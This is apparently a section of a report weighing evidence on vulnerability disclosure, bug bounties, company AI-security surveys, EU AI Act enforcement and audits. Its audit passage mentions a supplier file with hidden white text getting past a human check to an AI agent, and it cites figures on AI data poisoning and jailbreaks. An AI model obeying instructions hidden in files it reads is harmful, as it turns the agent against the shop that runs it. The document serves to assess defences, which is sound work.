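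### Do disclosure and bounties make systems safer?

Longpre and colleagues write in their paper on FLARE-AI that disclosure by outsiders has "demonstrably improved security" and made companies release patches much faster. The three studies they cite all concern ordinary software. The evidence for faster patches is much better than the evidence for improved security.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from the CERT coordination centre and SecurityFocus, a security information site, to measure how long companies took to release patches. Publishing a flaw made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, if unpublished flaws had a 1% chance of being patched each day, half would be patched after about 69 days. Once published, at 2.5% a day, half would be patched after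 about 27 days. Companies responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not published. A second set of data gave consistent results.

The study is good evidence that publicity puts pressure on companies. But it measured when patches came out, and customers still have to install them. Publication also tells attackers about the flaw, so a faster patch does not necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

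Walshe and Simpson asked people who run disclosure programmes whether the results had changed their organisation's security practices. Of the 38 who answered, 22 said yes, 13 said no and three were unsure. Respondents said yes for 16 of the 22 programmes that paid bounties for at least some reports, and for six of the 16 that paid none. Organisations that pay may already have taken security more seriously, so the payments may not explain the difference.

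Walshe and Simpson's study is also small. They contacted 950 organisations in 2021, received 39 complete responses and interviewed eight of the respondents. Organisations that had closed their programmes in frustration were unlikely to answer. Some respondents were overwhelmed by poor reports, while others received too few reports, and several said that product teams resisted fixing valid flaws. One said that junior engineers may patch a single bug and leave the same mistake elsewhere in the code. These answers are useful to anyone planning a programme, but they don't show that the programmes reduced the number of flaws or attacks.

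*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) uses a mathematical model, with no data on actual breaches. In the model, ethical and malicious hackers race to find each severe flaw, and only the winner gains. A bounty makes the ethical hackers try harder, so they win more often. Under certain conditions, the company's expected profit rises because it replaces some possible losses with smaller payments.

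In the model, under the same conditions, a company with a bounty also releases its software earlier than it otherwise would, because further testing before release is worth less to it. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that this result holds in practice only if the company can check reports and deploy fixes quickly, and they present bounties as an addition to internal testing. They also note that private reporting keeps customers uninformed while a flaw remains unfixed. The model calculates the benefit to the company, which is therefore not the same as the benefit to its customers.

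Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of bounty payments. They studied 957 flaws reported by 487 people and found no significant change in two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same. The number of new participants did not rise, but a few newcomers were unusually productive, and experienced hunters moved towards the most valuable targets.

These gains were expensive for flaws rated high or critical. The number of these flaws rose by 55%, from 9.88 a month to 15.33, while the average payment rose from about $2,300 to $7,600. Google's monthly spending on them rose by about $93,000, or roughly $17,000 for each extra flaw. That is more than the average payment because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway. It is still cheap if one of the extra flaws would have led to a serious breach. Most of the authors worked at Google, and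 they caution that outside events could have affected the results. The main analysis ends in 2024, before AI tools changed how people hunt for flaws.

The studies support a disclosure programme for the software around a model more strongly than one for the model's behaviour, because jailbreaks rarely have a clear patch date. *People were not happy when admitting mistakes* (Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 security professionals at 15 organisations, reports that adoption is uneven even for ordinary software.

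### What surveys of companies show

HackerOne surveyed 303 security leaders in January and February 2026. *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, Stephens's summary for the company, reports that 94% of their organisations had added AI systems in the past year, while 66% of the leaders said most of their AI systems go through formal security testing. Only 55% said they fully track unsanctioned AI use, and the true share is probably lower, since people can't easily know about tools they don't track.

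In the survey, 84% of organisations had experienced AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities in the past year. This is not a breach rate, because it includes vulnerabilities that may never have led to an attack, as well as hallucinations and other harmful outputs, which 46% reported.

The Australian Signals Directorate cites research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning, and the survey in which 13% reported breaches of their AI systems. It would be odd for poisoning alone to be nearly twice as common as all breaches, so the two surveys probably used different definitions or samples. The retail group can't use any of these figures as a benchmark without knowing what respondents were asked. IBM, which appears to be the source of the 13%, also sells security services, so its figure is not a fully independent check on HackerOne's.

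HackerOne sells the kind of testing that the article recommends, and Stephens runs a security testing consultancy, but one result doesn't help their case. Organisations with more AI systems reported more attacks and higher costs, and so did those that used more testing methods. The survey can't show whether testing works, because large companies have more to attack and more money for tests, and testing itself uncovers problems. A better study would follow similar companies over time and compare those that added a testing method with those that did not.

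### Outside checks by governments and auditors

Companies choose their own measures and can choose flattering ones. Governments have begun to ask for outside checks, though mainly of the companies that develop the most advanced models.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. Makers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

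The Commission used the new powers within weeks. It asked more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia for information about their safety and security measures and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 26 August). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models.

The Commission has not named the recipients. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A developer that got no request may therefore already be well known to the Commission.

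The Commission has limited capacity to check the answers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the 140 people in its AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request, and they also have other work.

In the United States, Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

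### How an audit differs from a hacker's test

An auditor compares what a company does with a written standard or the company's own promises. She reads policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether staff followed the rules over a period such as a year. An ethical hacker, by contrast, can prove a flaw with a single successful attack.

Suppose the shop promises that a person checks every supplier file before the agent can read it. An auditor picks 25 of the 300 files added that year and finds a signed check for each. This is reasonable evidence that staff follow the rule, because if they had skipped 10% of the files, she would have had about a 6% chance of drawing 25 checked ones. But a hunter can still get a lamp manual with white text past the check, as the September report showed. The auditor's finding is still correct, because she tested whether staff carry out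 the check, not whether it stops the attack.

The auditor would find problems that the hunter couldn't see from outside until somebody exploited them. She could compare the list of active keys with the inventory and notice that a contractor who left in March still has access to the test copy. She could also see that nobody has reviewed the alerts since August.

An audit's value also depends on who chooses the auditor. Longpre and colleagues distinguish evaluation by a company's own staff, by evaluators under contract and by independent outsiders. An auditor whom the developer picks and pays has the same reason to be lenient as a contracted tester. A bounty hunter is more independent but chooses what to examine, so her work gives no assurance about the parts she ignores.

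At an event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, the organisers gave participants documents that set out each model's intended use and scope. Participants then had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. A company could use the same method for an audit by publishing its security claims and paying hackers for evidence that one of them is false.

The shop is unlikely to face any of these legal checks, but it can ask its suppliers for their audit reports. It can then check which systems the auditor examined, over what period, and whether anyone attacked them. A report that covers a supplier's office network but leaves out the service that reads the shop's letters doesn't help the shop much.
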